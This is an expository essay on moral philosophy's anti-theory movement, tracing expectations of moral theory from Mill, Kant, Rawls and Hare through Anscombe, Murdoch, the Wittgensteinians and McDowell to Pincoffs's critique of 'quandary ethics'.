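# The 1980s anti-theory movement and the critique of quandary ethics

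## What moral philosophers expected of a theory before 1971

Anti-theory is the position in moral philosophy that moral practice, meaning the standards, habits and institutions by which a community lives, neither needs a system of general moral principles nor could be justified by one. Most of the arguments for it date from the 1980s, and many of the philosophers now called anti-theorists never adopted the label. Edmund Pincoffs had anticipated them in 1971, when he complained that moral philosophers had become preoccupied with perplexing cases. These complaints are hard to follow without knowing what philosophers then expected a moral theory to do. Those expectations came largely from utilitarianism and the ethics of Immanuel Kant.

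### One promise, two theories

Suppose Anna has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Friday somebody offers her a day's work for that Saturday at a very good wage, and she could use the money. May she break her promise?

A utilitarian looks at the consequences. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), held that acts are right to the extent that they tend to promote happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, and wrong to the extent that they tend to produce the opposite. Everyone's happiness counts, so Anna's lost wage matters no more than an equal loss to anybody else, and she must weigh it against her friend's ruined day and any damage to the trust between them. She may well be right to take the job if another helper is easy to find, but probably not if her friend has a bad back and nobody else to ask. Some utilitarians apply the test to rules instead of single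 acts, and Mill himself described morality as a set of rules whose observance would secure the best existence for all. On that version, Anna asks which rule about costly promises would do the most good if people generally followed it, and breaking her promise becomes harder to justify.

Kant would judge Anna's case by her maxim (the policy behind her act) rather than by the balance of happiness. She may act only on a maxim that she could will as a law for everyone. In the *Groundwork* (1785), Kant gives the example of a man short of money who borrows on a promise to repay that he knows he will not keep. If everyone in difficulty did the same, nobody would believe such promises, so the borrower's policy would destroy the trust it relies on. Anna's case is a little different, since she meant her promise when she made it. But her maxim would be roughly "I will break my word whenever keeping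 it costs me a good deal", and if everyone adopted that, promises would give no assurance in exactly the situations where people want it. So she must turn up on Saturday, however good the wage.

The result of the test depends heavily on how one words the maxim. Everyone could seemingly follow the policy "I will miss a friend's move if a life depends on it" without harming the practice of promising, and the test does not by itself determine which description of an act to examine. In the preface to the same book, which Thomas Kingsmill Abbott translated as *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant wrote that people need "a judgement sharpened by experience" to see where moral laws apply.

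### What a theory was for

The two theories can disagree about Anna, but they have the same structure. Each starts from a very general principle, adds the facts of the case and ends with a verdict. *What's New in… Ethics* (Aoudjit 2000), a survey of the later rebellion against theory, likewise describes modern moral reasoning as deducing answers for particular cases from a theory's principles.

A normative theory is a system of general principles meant to determine which acts are right and why. Philosophers expected a theory to state these principles, give people a procedure for deciding what to do, and settle conflicts between duties or interests. They also expected it to justify people's ordinary moral judgments or show which ones to give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), utilitarians and deontologists (who, like Kant, put duties before consequences)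 commonly hoped for a code of rules that would determine the right act in any particular case and that even a person without virtue could understand and apply correctly. The last requirement is remarkable because it would make moral knowledge rather like the knowledge in a good repair manual, which works equally well whatever the reader's character.

John Rawls's first published article, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), is probably the clearest attempt to say what a decision procedure in ethics would be. Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable procedure strong enough, at least in some cases, to decide between competing interests. An influential programme of the time aimed to analyse the meaning of moral concepts, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* presents the article as a turn from that work towards a general method of moral decision.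 Rawls thought that the objectivity of ethics depended on whether such a method exists. He modelled it on inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a hypothesis.

Rawls's procedure begins with a class of "competent judges". They have at least normal intelligence and an ordinary knowledge of the world, reconsider their opinions when they hear new reasons, try to allow for their own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Rawls avoided defining these judges by the principles they hold, because he wanted to use their verdicts as evidence for principles and the argument would otherwise have been circular.

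He then selected the "considered judgments" from the competent judges' verdicts. These are verdicts on real conflicts of interest, made by a judge who has looked into the facts, stands neither to gain nor to suffer by the outcome, and feels certain. Other competent judges must agree about similar cases, and none of them may have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle. The philosopher's task is to find an "explication" of these judgments, a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently to the same verdicts, case by case.

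Rawls gave three reasons to accept moral principles besides their fit with considered judgments. Competent judges should come to accept the principles freely after open discussion. The principles should resolve questions that still cause trouble, such as the justification of punishment. And when a principle conflicts with a considered judgment, people should sometimes decide that the judgment was mistaken. In Rawls's example, people often condemn others for character traits that those others could not have changed by choosing to, but they frequently withdraw the condemnation when reminded of the principle that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such traits.

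Rawls offered seven principles of justice and applied some of them to the Inquisition, which justified persecuting heretics by claiming that they endangered other people's salvation. One principle allows a society to deny one person's claim for the sake of another's only if evidence that meets the standards of inductive logic supports a reasonable expectation of direct and substantial interference. There was no such evidence about damnation, so by this principle the Inquisition acted unjustly.

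The article is less rigid than it may sound. Rawls denied that there is any mechanical way to discover principles, and he expected progress to come piece by piece. He excluded judgments about hypothetical cases and preferred cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to come up in ordinary life, so his evidence for principles does not come from puzzles. But he suggested that the main aim of ethics may be to formulate principles for conflicts of interest. He also held that a judgment is rational only if a justifiable principle could have produced it, a claim that an anti-theorist would ask him to justify.

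### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls's fourth test grew into the method he called reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice*, published in 1971, the same year as Pincoffs's complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they agree, taking relevant arguments and theories into account.

An example shows both directions of adjustment. Someone starts with the principle that you should return what you have borrowed when the owner asks for it. Then she considers a case from Plato's *Republic*, in which a friend who has lent someone a weapon asks for it back when he is out of his mind. She is surer that the weapon should be kept than she is of her principle, so she adds an exception for cases where returning the thing would put somebody in danger. Suppose she has also thought it harmless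 to keep a borrowed book that a rich neighbour will never miss. Keeping the book violates the revised principle, since returning it would endanger no one. She looks for a reason to add a second exception, finds none that she would accept from anybody else, and gives up her judgment about the book.

Rawls distinguished narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person does little more than tidy her initial opinions, from wide reflective equilibrium, in which she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them, and her general beliefs about people and societies. In the wide version, any judgment can be revised. The obvious worry is that the method ultimately relies on what people find convincing on reflection, and people can be calm, well informed, confident and badly wrong. Its defenders mostly answer that nobody can say which judgments lack justification until the reflection is over.

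### Hare's universal prescriptions

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare began from the logic of moral words. In *The Language of Morals* (1952) he argued that moral judgments are prescriptive, meaning that anyone who sincerely agrees that a person ought to do something thereby agrees to the imperative "let that person do it". He also held that they are universalizable, so that whoever makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every case with the same general features, no matter who is in which position.

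In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) Hare turned these two features into a method of argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* sets out his example. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B can consistently decide to imprison A. But if B thinks he *ought* to imprison A, he accepts a principle under which C ought to imprison B, and he is unlikely to prescribe that. The argument still applies if B has no debts, because the principle also covers the imaginary case in which B is in A's place. Similarly, if Anna concludes that she ought to take the job and leave her friend among the boxes, she must be ready to prescribe that her friend do the same to her.

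Hare insisted that a universal principle need not be a general one. A principle is universal if it refers to no particular individual, and general if it covers a wide class of acts or agents. "Always give true evidence on oath" is just as universal as "Always tell the truth" but far more specific. So universalizability does not restrict anyone to a few simple rules, and an attack on simple rules does not refute Hare. He also thought that many decisions establish a principle instead of following from one the person already held.

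Hare's argument ran into difficulty with the person he called the fanatic, whose belief that debtors deserve harsh treatment is so firm that he would accept prison if he were a debtor himself. In 1963 Hare conceded that the argument would not work against such a person. Later he argued that anyone who prescribes universally must give equal weight to everybody's preferences, which led him to a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences. Many readers found it implausible that such a definite moral theory could follow from the meaning of "ought".

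### Dilemmas and hard cases

Rawls and Hare both wanted to settle moral conflicts, but some may be impossible to settle. In ordinary speech any painful choice is a dilemma, but philosophers use the word more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a dilemma as a situation in which morality requires a person to do each of two things, she can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other, so she does something wrong whichever she chooses. Plato's example of the borrowed weapon doesn't meet this definition because the danger of returning it plainly outweighs the debt. A stronger candidate comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard in a Nazi camp tells a mother she may save one of her two children by choosing which one will die. If she refuses to choose, the guards will kill both.

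A case can be very hard without being a dilemma. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who wanted to join the fight against the Germans, who had killed his brother, but who was his mother's only consolation. Perhaps neither duty outweighed the other, or perhaps one did and he could not tell which, because he could not foresee whether he would be of any use as a soldier. Not knowing the answer does not show that there is none. The same is true of invented puzzles such as the trolley problem, which is about turning a runaway tram away from five people and towards one.

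Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who believed in several independent duties, all assumed that an adequate theory leaves no room for dilemmas in the strict sense. They had a practical reason, since a theory that demands two incompatible acts gives no usable guidance. There is also a logical argument. Write O for "ought to do" and C for "can do", and let A and B be the two acts:

1. OA, OB, and not C(A and B). This is the dilemma.
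2. If OA and OB, then O(A and B). Separate obligations add up.
3. If O(A and B), then C(A and B). "Ought" implies "can".

Lines 1 and 2 imply O(A and B), and line 3 then implies C(A and B), which contradicts line 1. So anyone who believes in dilemmas has to reject line 2, as Bernard Williams did in 1965, or line 3. Anyone who keeps both must deny that Sophie's choice is a dilemma, usually by saying that she has a single duty, to save one child or the other, and fulfils it whichever child she picks.

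### Virtue and codifiability

Character has hardly come up so far, which is fairly typical of the moral philosophy the critics had in mind. A virtue is a settled trait, such as kindness or honesty, that shows in what a person notices, feels, chooses and does. An honest person avoids lies, but she also dislikes seeing other people deceived, prefers honest friends, and counts "that would be a lie" as a reason in itself, whether or not anyone would find her out. If Anna is a reliable friend, the wage may tempt her less than it would tempt someone else, and if she has to cancel she will look for a replacement and feel bad about it. A verdict on whether she may cancel covers very little of this.

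Philosophers usually work out which acts are right first, and then define virtue as a disposition to perform them. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, calls this explaining virtue "from the outside in". He connects it with the assumption that a moral outlook is codifiable, meaning that it could be written down as rules that settle every case without further judgment. A rule and the facts of the case would be the premises of a syllogism, and the verdict would follow. McDowell finds it quite implausible that any reasonably adult outlook is like this. However subtle the code, its author would eventually meet a case where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, and this need not be because she had changed her mind. On his view, moral questions can still have right answers, and a kind person knows what the situation requires even though no formula captures everything she knows.

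### Two complaints

The critics who came after 1971 made two separate complaints. The first was about the focus on hard cases. Pincoffs gave the name "quandary ethics" to moral philosophy that treats deciding what to do in perplexing situations as its main task, which he thought was a mistake. The second was about theory itself. Critics denied that moral practice needs a system of principles behind it, or that such a system could justify it.

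A person can accept either the critique of quandary ethics or the rejection of moral theory without accepting the other. Mill wrote that utilitarianism could attain its end only if people generally cultivated nobleness of character, so a utilitarian could agree that philosophers spend too long on quandaries and still keep the greatest happiness principle. A casuist, who settles difficult cases by comparing them with clear ones, can think that ethics is about hard cases and still see no use for a theory.

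## Anscombe, Murdoch and the Wittgensteinians, 1958 to 1979

Neither complaint was entirely new in 1971. The critics' ideas about character owed a good deal to Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who had all studied at Oxford and wanted moral philosophers to take the virtues seriously again. The critics' ideas about rules mostly go back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Philosophical Investigations* came out in 1953, two years after his death. Annette Baier is a partial exception, since she owed more to David Hume. The two sources disagree on several important points, even though Anscombe was Wittgenstein's pupil and translator.

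### A law without a lawgiver

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) advised philosophers to stop doing moral philosophy until they had an adequate philosophy of psychology. She also wanted them to give up "moral obligation", "moral duty" and the moral sense of "ought", if they could.

Anscombe did not object to the ordinary "ought", as in saying that a machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil. The moral "ought" is different, she thought, because it suggests a verdict, like "guilty". She explained this difference historically. Jews, Stoics and Christians believed that divine law required the virtues, so they could intelligibly speak of being bound, permitted or excused. Aristotle, who had no such belief, called acts unjust or disgraceful but had no blanket word for "wrong" in the sense of "illicit". Christianity then dominated Europe for so long that the legal vocabulary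 became part of ordinary speech, and it stayed there after many people had stopped believing in the law. Anscombe compared this to a society that has abolished and forgotten its criminal courts but still calls certain acts "criminal", a word that would keep its force even though it no longer made sense. Alasdair MacIntyre, who contributed to the 1989 anthology of writings against moral theory, later gave a similar account on a larger scale.

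Anscombe considered several ways to keep the idea of moral law without a divine lawgiver. She rejected the norms of a society as a source because such norms can be bad. She thought Kant's idea that each person legislates for himself was absurd, since legislation requires a superior power, and compared it to calling every decision a vote carried by one to nil. A contract, she argued, binds only people who know they have entered it. Finally, she considered treating the virtues as the norm for human beings, as a full set of teeth is the norm. She saw no harm in that, but pointed out that "norm" would then no longer mean "law".

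Anscombe proposed that people ask whether an act was, say, untruthful or unjust, instead of whether it was wrong. Sometimes the answer would be obvious. If a court punishes a man for something that everyone involved knows he did not do, she argued, nobody who understands the word "unjust" can argue that the punishment is just. English moral philosophers since Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, had left open whether such a punishment might be "morally right" if enough depended on it. Anscombe introduced the word "consequentialism" for their outlook.

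When Anscombe first presented "Modern Moral Philosophy", somebody objected with the case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She answered that such cases assume there are only two options, which nobody can know in advance. The government might pretend to comply and arrange an escape. She also suspected that people who practise making terrible choices in imagination become readier to approve of similar acts in ordinary life. She offered no evidence for this, and it may be false, but her point that there may be other options doesn't depend on it.

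R. W. Beardsmore, a colleague of the Wittgensteinian philosophers Peter Winch and D. Z. Phillips, thought that Anscombe had tied obligation too closely to God. Whittaker describes Beardsmore's examples in *R. W. Beardsmore*. A doctor may feel that she cannot refuse an emergency call, and a trade unionist that he cannot cross a picket line, though neither thinks that God commands it. The doctor's freedom to leave her profession does not set her case apart, because a believer could equally lose his faith. Anscombe might reply that these obligations come from the rules of a role, and that she was criticizing an "ought" that claims authority outside any such setting. But Beardsmore also said that he could not sell his children into slavery, and it would be odd to explain that by the rules of a role.

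Anscombe admitted that her positive programme was unfinished. To show that an unjust person is a bad one, she needed an account of human nature, action, virtue and above all flourishing, which she thought nobody could yet supply. For example, a just man who is hungry, friendless and in pain does not obviously flourish. She also accepted some general principles, since she held that some kinds of act are forbidden whatever the consequences.

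### Kind, cruel and rude

Foot and Murdoch both wrote against Hare's picture of morality, on which a person chooses principles and prescribes them to everyone. In two papers of 1958, Foot denied that just anything could serve as such a principle. If someone says that clasping your hands three times in an hour is a good action, she argued, we do not know what he means until he tells us more. She also argued that behaviour is rude, roughly, if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, so someone who admits that a remark did this cannot deny that it was rude by appealing to different principles.

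"Kind" and "cruel" are similar. If I call a joke cruel, I tell you something about the victim's pain and the joker's attitude to it, whereas if I call it wrong, you learn little except that I condemn it. Anna's friend would likewise learn more about her cancelled promise from hearing it called thoughtless or disloyal than from hearing that it violated a duty. Bernard Williams, another contributor to the 1989 anthology, later popularized the term "thick concepts" for such ideas.

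Hare could reply that the facts may settle whether a remark was rude, but not whether one ought to avoid rudeness. Foot's answer at the time was that the virtues are connected with human good and harm, and that a person needs them for his own sake. According to Kuusela and De Mesel's *Introduction* to a collection on Wittgenstein and moral philosophy, Lars Hertzberg objects that Foot drew too stark a contrast between natural desires and moral demands. Someone may care about those demands without any self-interested reason, and perhaps without any reason at all. I think Foot's point about "rude" survives this objection, but her account of why anyone should care about the virtues is more vulnerable to it.

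Murdoch's best-known example, from *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), concerns a mother-in-law who always behaves impeccably towards her son's wife but privately finds her vulgar and tiresomely juvenile. She comes to suspect herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and gradually sees the young woman as refreshingly simple and youthful. She has made no decision about what to do, and her outward conduct has not changed. Murdoch thought she had nevertheless been doing something moral all along, and words like "right" and "duty" are of little use for describing it.

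In *A House of Theory*, published in *Partisan Review* in 1959, Murdoch called for more moral theory, by which she meant a richer set of concepts for thinking about society rather than a procedure for reaching verdicts. She argued that British socialism had acquired techniques but lost the ability to explain its ideals, and she partly blamed philosophers. They pictured a moral agent as someone who surveys the facts, makes a sensible choice and defends it by simple principles, and they ignored the "intermediate area of concepts" in which people work out what they are looking at. She agreed that philosophers had shown that the old metaphysical systems could not prove moral beliefs, but she thought moral theorizing still had a point because its purpose was moral understanding. She considered giving it up a moral choice in itself, and a bad one, because it would leave ordinary people at the mercy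 of experts.

### No rule applies itself

Wittgenstein's argument about rules, which McDowell explains clearly, begins with an example from arithmetic. A teacher tells a pupil to add 2 each time. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008. The teacher protests, but the pupil sincerely believes that he is going on in the same way.

Everything the pupil had done before 1000 was compatible with both continuations. The teacher can give him a second rule to explain the first, but he might apply that one strangely too, and so on for any further rule. Supposing that people who continue correctly have a mental mechanism containing all the later steps doesn't help, because the only evidence for it is also the finite number of steps they have taken so far. The argument accepts that 1002 comes next, and explains our confidence in this by the fact that people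 with a common training and common human reactions find the same things similar. Wittgenstein called this shared background a form of life.

Winch first applied the idea to the social sciences. Hertzberg explains in *Peter Winch* that Winch held that an observer cannot tell which acts count as "doing the same thing" without understanding the practice they belong to. This matters for ethics because a theory requires people to treat like cases alike, and they need to know which cases are alike before they can apply it. For example, the rule "Keep your promises" does not settle whether a cheerful remark in a pub was a promise.

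In *Ethics and Action* (1972), Winch attacked the idea of theory as a "calculus of action" (quoted in Hämäläinen, *Theory vs. Anti-theory in Ethics*). In "Moral Integrity", an essay in the same book, he questioned the assumption that morality guides people past difficulties. Strandberg (2026) takes up the argument in *Moral Tegrity*. Most obstacles between a person and his goal would be easier to overcome if he had no morals. Anna, for instance, could just take the Saturday job. She has a difficulty only because she already sees that her friend is relying on her, and no principle for solving moral problems can explain how she came to see one. Her morality shows in which alternatives she considers as well as in the one she picks.

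Winch also challenged universalizability, using Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. Billy, a sailor, strikes and kills an officer who has falsely accused him. Captain Vere considers him innocent before God but has him condemned under naval law. Winch concluded that he could not have condemned Billy, but he denied that either he or Vere had to be mistaken. He limited his claim to a person's judgments about what he himself must do. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006) defends the argument and claims that nobody has refuted it.

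A follower of Hare could say that the difference between Winch's character and Vere's is a relevant difference between the cases. This saves the principle but risks making it idle, since almost any disagreement could then be explained away. *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) argues instead that Winch's examples do not show that the principle is idle, and that people face dilemmas only where moral theory fails to give an answer. Lynette Reid, whose chapter Kuusela and De Mesel summarise, points out that the case relies on a contrast between morality and political duty. This seems a real weakness, because Vere is a captain in wartime and the story may show more about holding an office than about moral judgment in general.

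Phillips worked on similar lines with H. O. Mounce. In *Moral Practices* (1970), they ask whether the facts can ever logically commit a person to a moral conclusion. They hold that people who share a practice of truthfulness need no theory to get from "that was a lie" to a criticism of it, and that there is no standpoint outside all such practices from which to justify the step.

### What a kind person knows

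McDowell brought the two sources together in 1979. He compares the kind person's knowledge to a capacity for perception. This knowledge has to cover more than other people's feelings. Sometimes an act will upset one person, but another person's right to it is what matters, and a kind person must be able to tell when that is so. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the others.

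He then has to explain how someone can act consistently on this knowledge if no code contains it. He gives the example of a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She cares about both the party and the friend, but she sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters here. No ranking of concerns fixed in advance would pick out the right fact every time. Someone who disagrees with her may not have missed a premise, and she may end up saying "But don't you see?" She can still argue by describing the case differently or explaining the point of a concept, though these arguments will not compel agreement as a proof does.

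McDowell relies on Wittgenstein to answer an objection many philosophers would make, that a judgment of this sort must be arbitrary because it has no formula behind it. Even following the instruction "Add 2" depends on shared reactions, so depending on them does not make a judgment arbitrary.

The rule-following argument does not, however, show that morality is uncodifiable. It applies equally to arithmetic, which has excellent formulas. McDowell accepts this and notes that mathematics, unlike ethics, has no hard cases of the relevant kind. He bases his claim that no code could capture a moral outlook on Aristotle's separate observation that the best generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part. That is plausible, but a utilitarian will say that we should distrust our reaction when an implication of the greatest happiness principle strikes us as wrong. McDowell suggests that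 utilitarianism attracts people because they are anxious for a decision procedure, but the principle might be true even if he is right about their motives.

### Does the need for judgment make theory useless?

The fact that every rule needs judgment to apply it doesn't show that a system of moral rules is useless. Judges need judgment to apply statutes, and nobody infers that legislatures should stop passing them. Kant expected people to need experienced judgment in applying moral laws.

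Anscombe's paper illustrates how a moral outlook can leave a great deal to judgment and still include some judgments that hold without exception. She held that whether a particular delay in paying a debt is unjust depends on "what's reasonable", and that one can explain this standard only by giving examples. But she also held that punishing a man for what he is known not to have done is unjust in every possible case.

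A theorist can therefore grant the whole rule-following argument and keep a theory that identifies relevant considerations, exposes inconsistent verdicts and sometimes gives people grounds to change their minds. But he must give up the hope that a person without virtue could apply the theory correctly in every case, which is a serious loss for anyone who wanted instructions that work without good judgment. To conclude that theory is useless, the critic needs a further premise, for instance that people with good judgment gain nothing from a theory, or that theories make their judgment worse. McDowell's position has a matching difficulty, which critics of virtue ethics would press, since it seems to offer little guidance to people who do not already see what a kind person sees.

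### Where the two sources conflict

The most serious conflict is over human nature. Anscombe hoped that an account of flourishing would eventually show why people need the virtues. In *On Morality's having a Point*, Phillips and Mounce began with her "rather startling advice" and the suggestion that people might need courage and honesty as a plant needs water, which they rejected. Botanists can agree on whether a plant is flourishing without agreeing about anything moral. But people with different values will disagree about whether life has gone well, in what matters most, for a man who goes to prison because he will not betray his friends, so human flourishing can hardly serve as a neutral basis for their values. Beardsmore likewise denied that biology could supply the basis. People who kill their children are biologically human, and calling them inhuman is already a moral judgment.

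McDowell tried to keep Aristotle's virtues without an external foundation. He held that only someone who at least understands the virtuous outlook from within can see that virtue is rational, and he criticised Foot for seeking an outside guarantee of this in people's desires. This makes him easier to reconcile with Wittgenstein, but he cannot give Anscombe the proof she was looking for.

The Wittgensteinians and Anscombe also differed over custom. They held that people learn to judge within shared practices, whereas she thought it unlikely that all of a society's conventional standards would be decent. One can accept both claims, but then one needs to explain how people who learned to judge within a practice can come to see that it is rotten.

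Winch's criticism of appeals to duty also applies to the vocabulary of the virtues. He discussed Mrs Solness in Henrik Ibsen's *The Master Builder*, who tells a guest that she will do her best for her because it is only her duty. Winch found this a kind of moral corruption, and thought we would regard her very differently if she had simply hoped that the guest would be comfortable. Strandberg observes that it would be no better if Mrs Solness said she was doing what hospitality required, because she would still be attending to her own virtue when she should be attending to her guest.

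## Pincoffs against quandary ethics, 1971 to 1986

Edmund Pincoffs, who taught at the University of Texas and had already written a book on the justification of legal punishment, gave quandary ethics its name in his article *Quandary ethics* (Pincoffs, 1971). He began with a consensus about ethics so general, he wrote, that it would be tedious to document, though Huff notes in *What Does Knowledge Have to do with Ethics?* that he did document it. On this view, ethics is concerned with problems, meaning situations in which it is difficult to know what one should do. It benefits people who face such problems and want rational grounds for a decision. Moral philosophers should therefore mainly look for those grounds, which they often take to be rules and the principles behind them.

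Pincoffs thought moral problems were worth studying, but he worried that people would come to think ethics contained nothing else. Stanley Hauerwas and Alasdair MacIntyre reprinted his article in their 1983 anthology *Revisions*, alongside essays by Murdoch and Baier.

### What Aristotle was doing

Pincoffs argued that Aristotle and other great moral philosophers cared about "moral enlightenment, education, and the good for man" and were not trying to supply grounds for difficult decisions. *Quandary Ethics* (2007), a student's summary of the article, quotes that phrase from him. Aristotle studied the qualities of character that people should acquire or avoid, so anyone who reads him for solutions to moral problems will misread him.

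Aristotle's doctrine of the mean is a good example. He held that each virtue lies between two faults, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. The doctrine helps explain what courage is, how it can go wrong in either direction, and which way a particular person needs to correct himself. It gives very little guidance on what Anna should do about Saturday, and many students have complained about this lack of guidance.

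But ancient philosophers did discuss quandaries. In the last of the three books of *On Duties*, Cicero describes a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and knows that more ships are on the way. He reports that two leading Stoics disagreed about whether the merchant may sell at the famine price without telling anyone. One held that he must tell his customers, and the other that he need only obey the law and not lie. Catholic casuists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries later filled volumes with such cases. Pincoffs's history is therefore plausible only as a claim about how much of ethics was devoted to hard cases.

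Even an accurate history would not show that the newer conception is mistaken, since a field can improve by changing its aims, as chemistry did when chemists stopped trying to make gold. But the history does show that philosophers had a choice about what to study, which is easy to forget when everyone has made the same choice. Anscombe's contrast between Aristotle and the moderns had a similar effect.

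### The people who have the problems

Quandary ethicists typically ask what "we" should do in a given situation. Pincoffs wrote that this "we" is more than a placeholder and refers to "those of us who were well brought up", who have some experience of life, know something of how society works and have some control over the direction of their lives. Such people come to a problem with their characters already formed, and these partly determine which problems they have.

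Winch had made much the same point in "Moral Integrity" (1968). A callous person in Anna's place would have no difficulty about Saturday, and a very loyal one might have none either. But Pincoffs drew a practical conclusion. He thought that some quandaries come from moral ineptness or "pathological fixation", and that ethics should discourage people from entertaining them. If Anna keeps promising the same Saturday to two different friends, she needs to keep track of her plans more than she needs a principle for ranking promises. A man who loses sleep over a trivial question, such as whether he was entitled to the last biscuit, needs a sense of proportion. Pincoffs compared the moral philosopher to someone who prescribes a healthy way of life instead of curing illnesses.

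This seems right but incomplete, because a good character can also create quandaries. Sartre's student was torn because he was both a devoted son and a patriot, and he could have avoided the difficulty by being less devoted or less patriotic. Sensitive people notice claims on them that others miss, so they may well face more hard decisions. Some quandaries also arise despite good character, just as some people who live sensibly still get ill and need a doctor.

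Pincoffs's "we" also refers to fairly comfortable people. Many people have little control over the direction of their lives, and many had a poor upbringing. *Quandary Ethics* ends by asking what happens to someone whose teachers taught him vices instead of virtues. Pincoffs could reply that this is why philosophers should think about moral education. But an adult who suspects that his own education was bad needs some way to criticise it, and telling him to rely on the character it gave him does not help.

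### Modern problems and hard cases

Pincoffs expected his opponents to say that modern life is so unusually full of problems that an ethics of character no longer suits it. He answered that people in equally troubled times had thought about ethics in terms of character. This is a fair reply, since Aristotle lived through the Macedonian conquest of Greece. Pincoffs added that even if modern times were worse, we would have no good reason to think that rules survive change better than character does. At best, this argument shows that neither approach has the advantage, because it gives no reason to think that character survives change better.

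Some modern problems also require a rule because no earlier practice covers them. Once ventilators could keep a patient breathing after the brain had stopped working, doctors had to decide when such a patient was dead, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed criteria. Two equally compassionate doctors might have given different answers, and a hospital cannot let the time of death depend on which doctor is on duty.

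Other cases remain hard even after the rules are settled. *Professional ethics*, an article on neonatal intensive care, applies Martha Nussbaum's distinction between the obvious question and the tragic question to decisions about babies born at the limit of viability. The obvious question is what to do, and the tragic question is whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Staff who only compare costs and benefits may answer the first and never notice the second. The difficulty does not arise from staff being inept or fixated, and no improvement in their characters would remove it. Louden (1984), in *On Some Vices of Virtue Ethics*, raised the related objection that virtue ethics gives people too little guidance about what to do.

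Pragmatists think that moral reflection properly begins with problems. *Developing a ‘moral compass tool’ based on moral case deliberations* follows them in holding that people start to reflect on their morality when they meet a problem with their existing moral routines. The tool, six questions for care workers, therefore begins with "What is your dilemma?" Later questions cover what causes the doubt and how things look to the other people involved. Kellogg, in *Moral Dilemmas, Ethical Particularism, and Dewey’s Continuum of Normative Inquiry*, argues from examples in law that philosophers miss this kind of inquiry when they study hypothetical dilemmas like the trolley problem, because the dimensions of a real conflict emerge only through experience. This defence of hard cases drops much of what Pincoffs disliked, since it starts from difficulties that people have actually had and does not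 treat the answer as something to deduce from existing principles.

In the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics interview *A philosopher, cultural theorist, and novelist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah says that recognising a moral problem and describing it correctly is usually harder than solving it. He grants that trolley problems are interesting but says they encourage the mistaken thought that the great challenge is to solve such puzzles. For example, a doctor who sees only that a patient is in pain and that he could relieve it will miss the fact that she is a Christian Scientist who does not want medicine. Appiah, who writes an advice column for *The New York Times Magazine*, has found that his correspondents have often overlooked something important about the situation.

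*The Care Dialog* applies Appiah's complaint to hospitals. Ethics consultants usually come in when somebody presents a case, so they concentrate on a more or less momentary decision and leave out wider questions about the good life. Huff makes a similar criticism of professional ethics courses, in which the teacher's case has already defined the problem. He and his colleagues studied moral exemplars in computing and found that they had built their careers around particular goals, such as helping disabled people or reforming privacy law, within the limits that their organisations set. Their careers were not mainly a series of ethical decisions. This is the sort of evidence that Pincoffs's argument needs, although exemplars are unusual by definition, so the finding may not tell us much about everyone else.

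Pincoffs's complaint is therefore a stronger objection to an account of individual moral life than to the study of hard cases by institutions. Hospitals, courts and, more recently, makers of self-driving cars must settle some of these cases in advance and explain their decisions to strangers.

### The traffic court and the school board

Pincoffs thought that quandary ethicists expect people to deliberate about their own lives the way a judge decides a traffic case. The judge needs to know what the rule is, whether the driver broke it, and whether an accepted exception covers him. It does not help the driver to explain that he was hurrying home or wanted to go to a concert. Similarly, on their view, I may consider the agreements I have made, since they would bind anyone who had made them. But I may not consider my own wants or characteristics, because the right answer must be right for anyone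 in my situation.

Pincoffs's counterexample is a school-board meeting. In 1971 many American school boards were arguing over how to desegregate their schools. If the issue of segregation has been a large part of Pincoffs's life and people associate him with the board's decision, he may have to attend even though others need not.

Suppose he has a neighbour who also opposes segregation, has the same evening free, and has promised nobody anything. A traffic judge would see no difference between them, and would have to rule either that both must go to the meeting or that neither need. But if he stays at home, he abandons something he has made central to his life, whereas she only misses a meeting. The people who campaigned with him may also wonder whether he ever meant it. He can therefore think that he must go without thinking that she must. He is not making an exception in his own favour,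 since he is the one who gives up an evening.

The example mixes other people's expectations with the man's own ideals. Utilitarians and Kantians can easily recognise the expectations as a reason. He has encouraged others to rely on him, which comes close to making a promise, and his absence might discourage them. To see whether his ideals matter in themselves, suppose he has just moved to a town where nobody knows him. Many people would still think he has a reason to go that his neighbour lacks, and would understand if he felt ashamed of staying in. It is less clear that anyone could blame him. Pincoffs might not have minded this, because he held that a person who acts on this kind of moral obligation holds only himself to it.

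Hare could accept nearly all of this. He distinguished universal principles from general ones, and a universal principle can include ideals. "Anyone who has made the fight against segregation central to his life ought to attend a meeting that will decide it" refers to no particular individual, and it applies to the campaigner but not to his neighbour. So the school-board example does not refute universalizability. It counts only against theorists who leave ideals out of their description of the case, which no theorist has to do.

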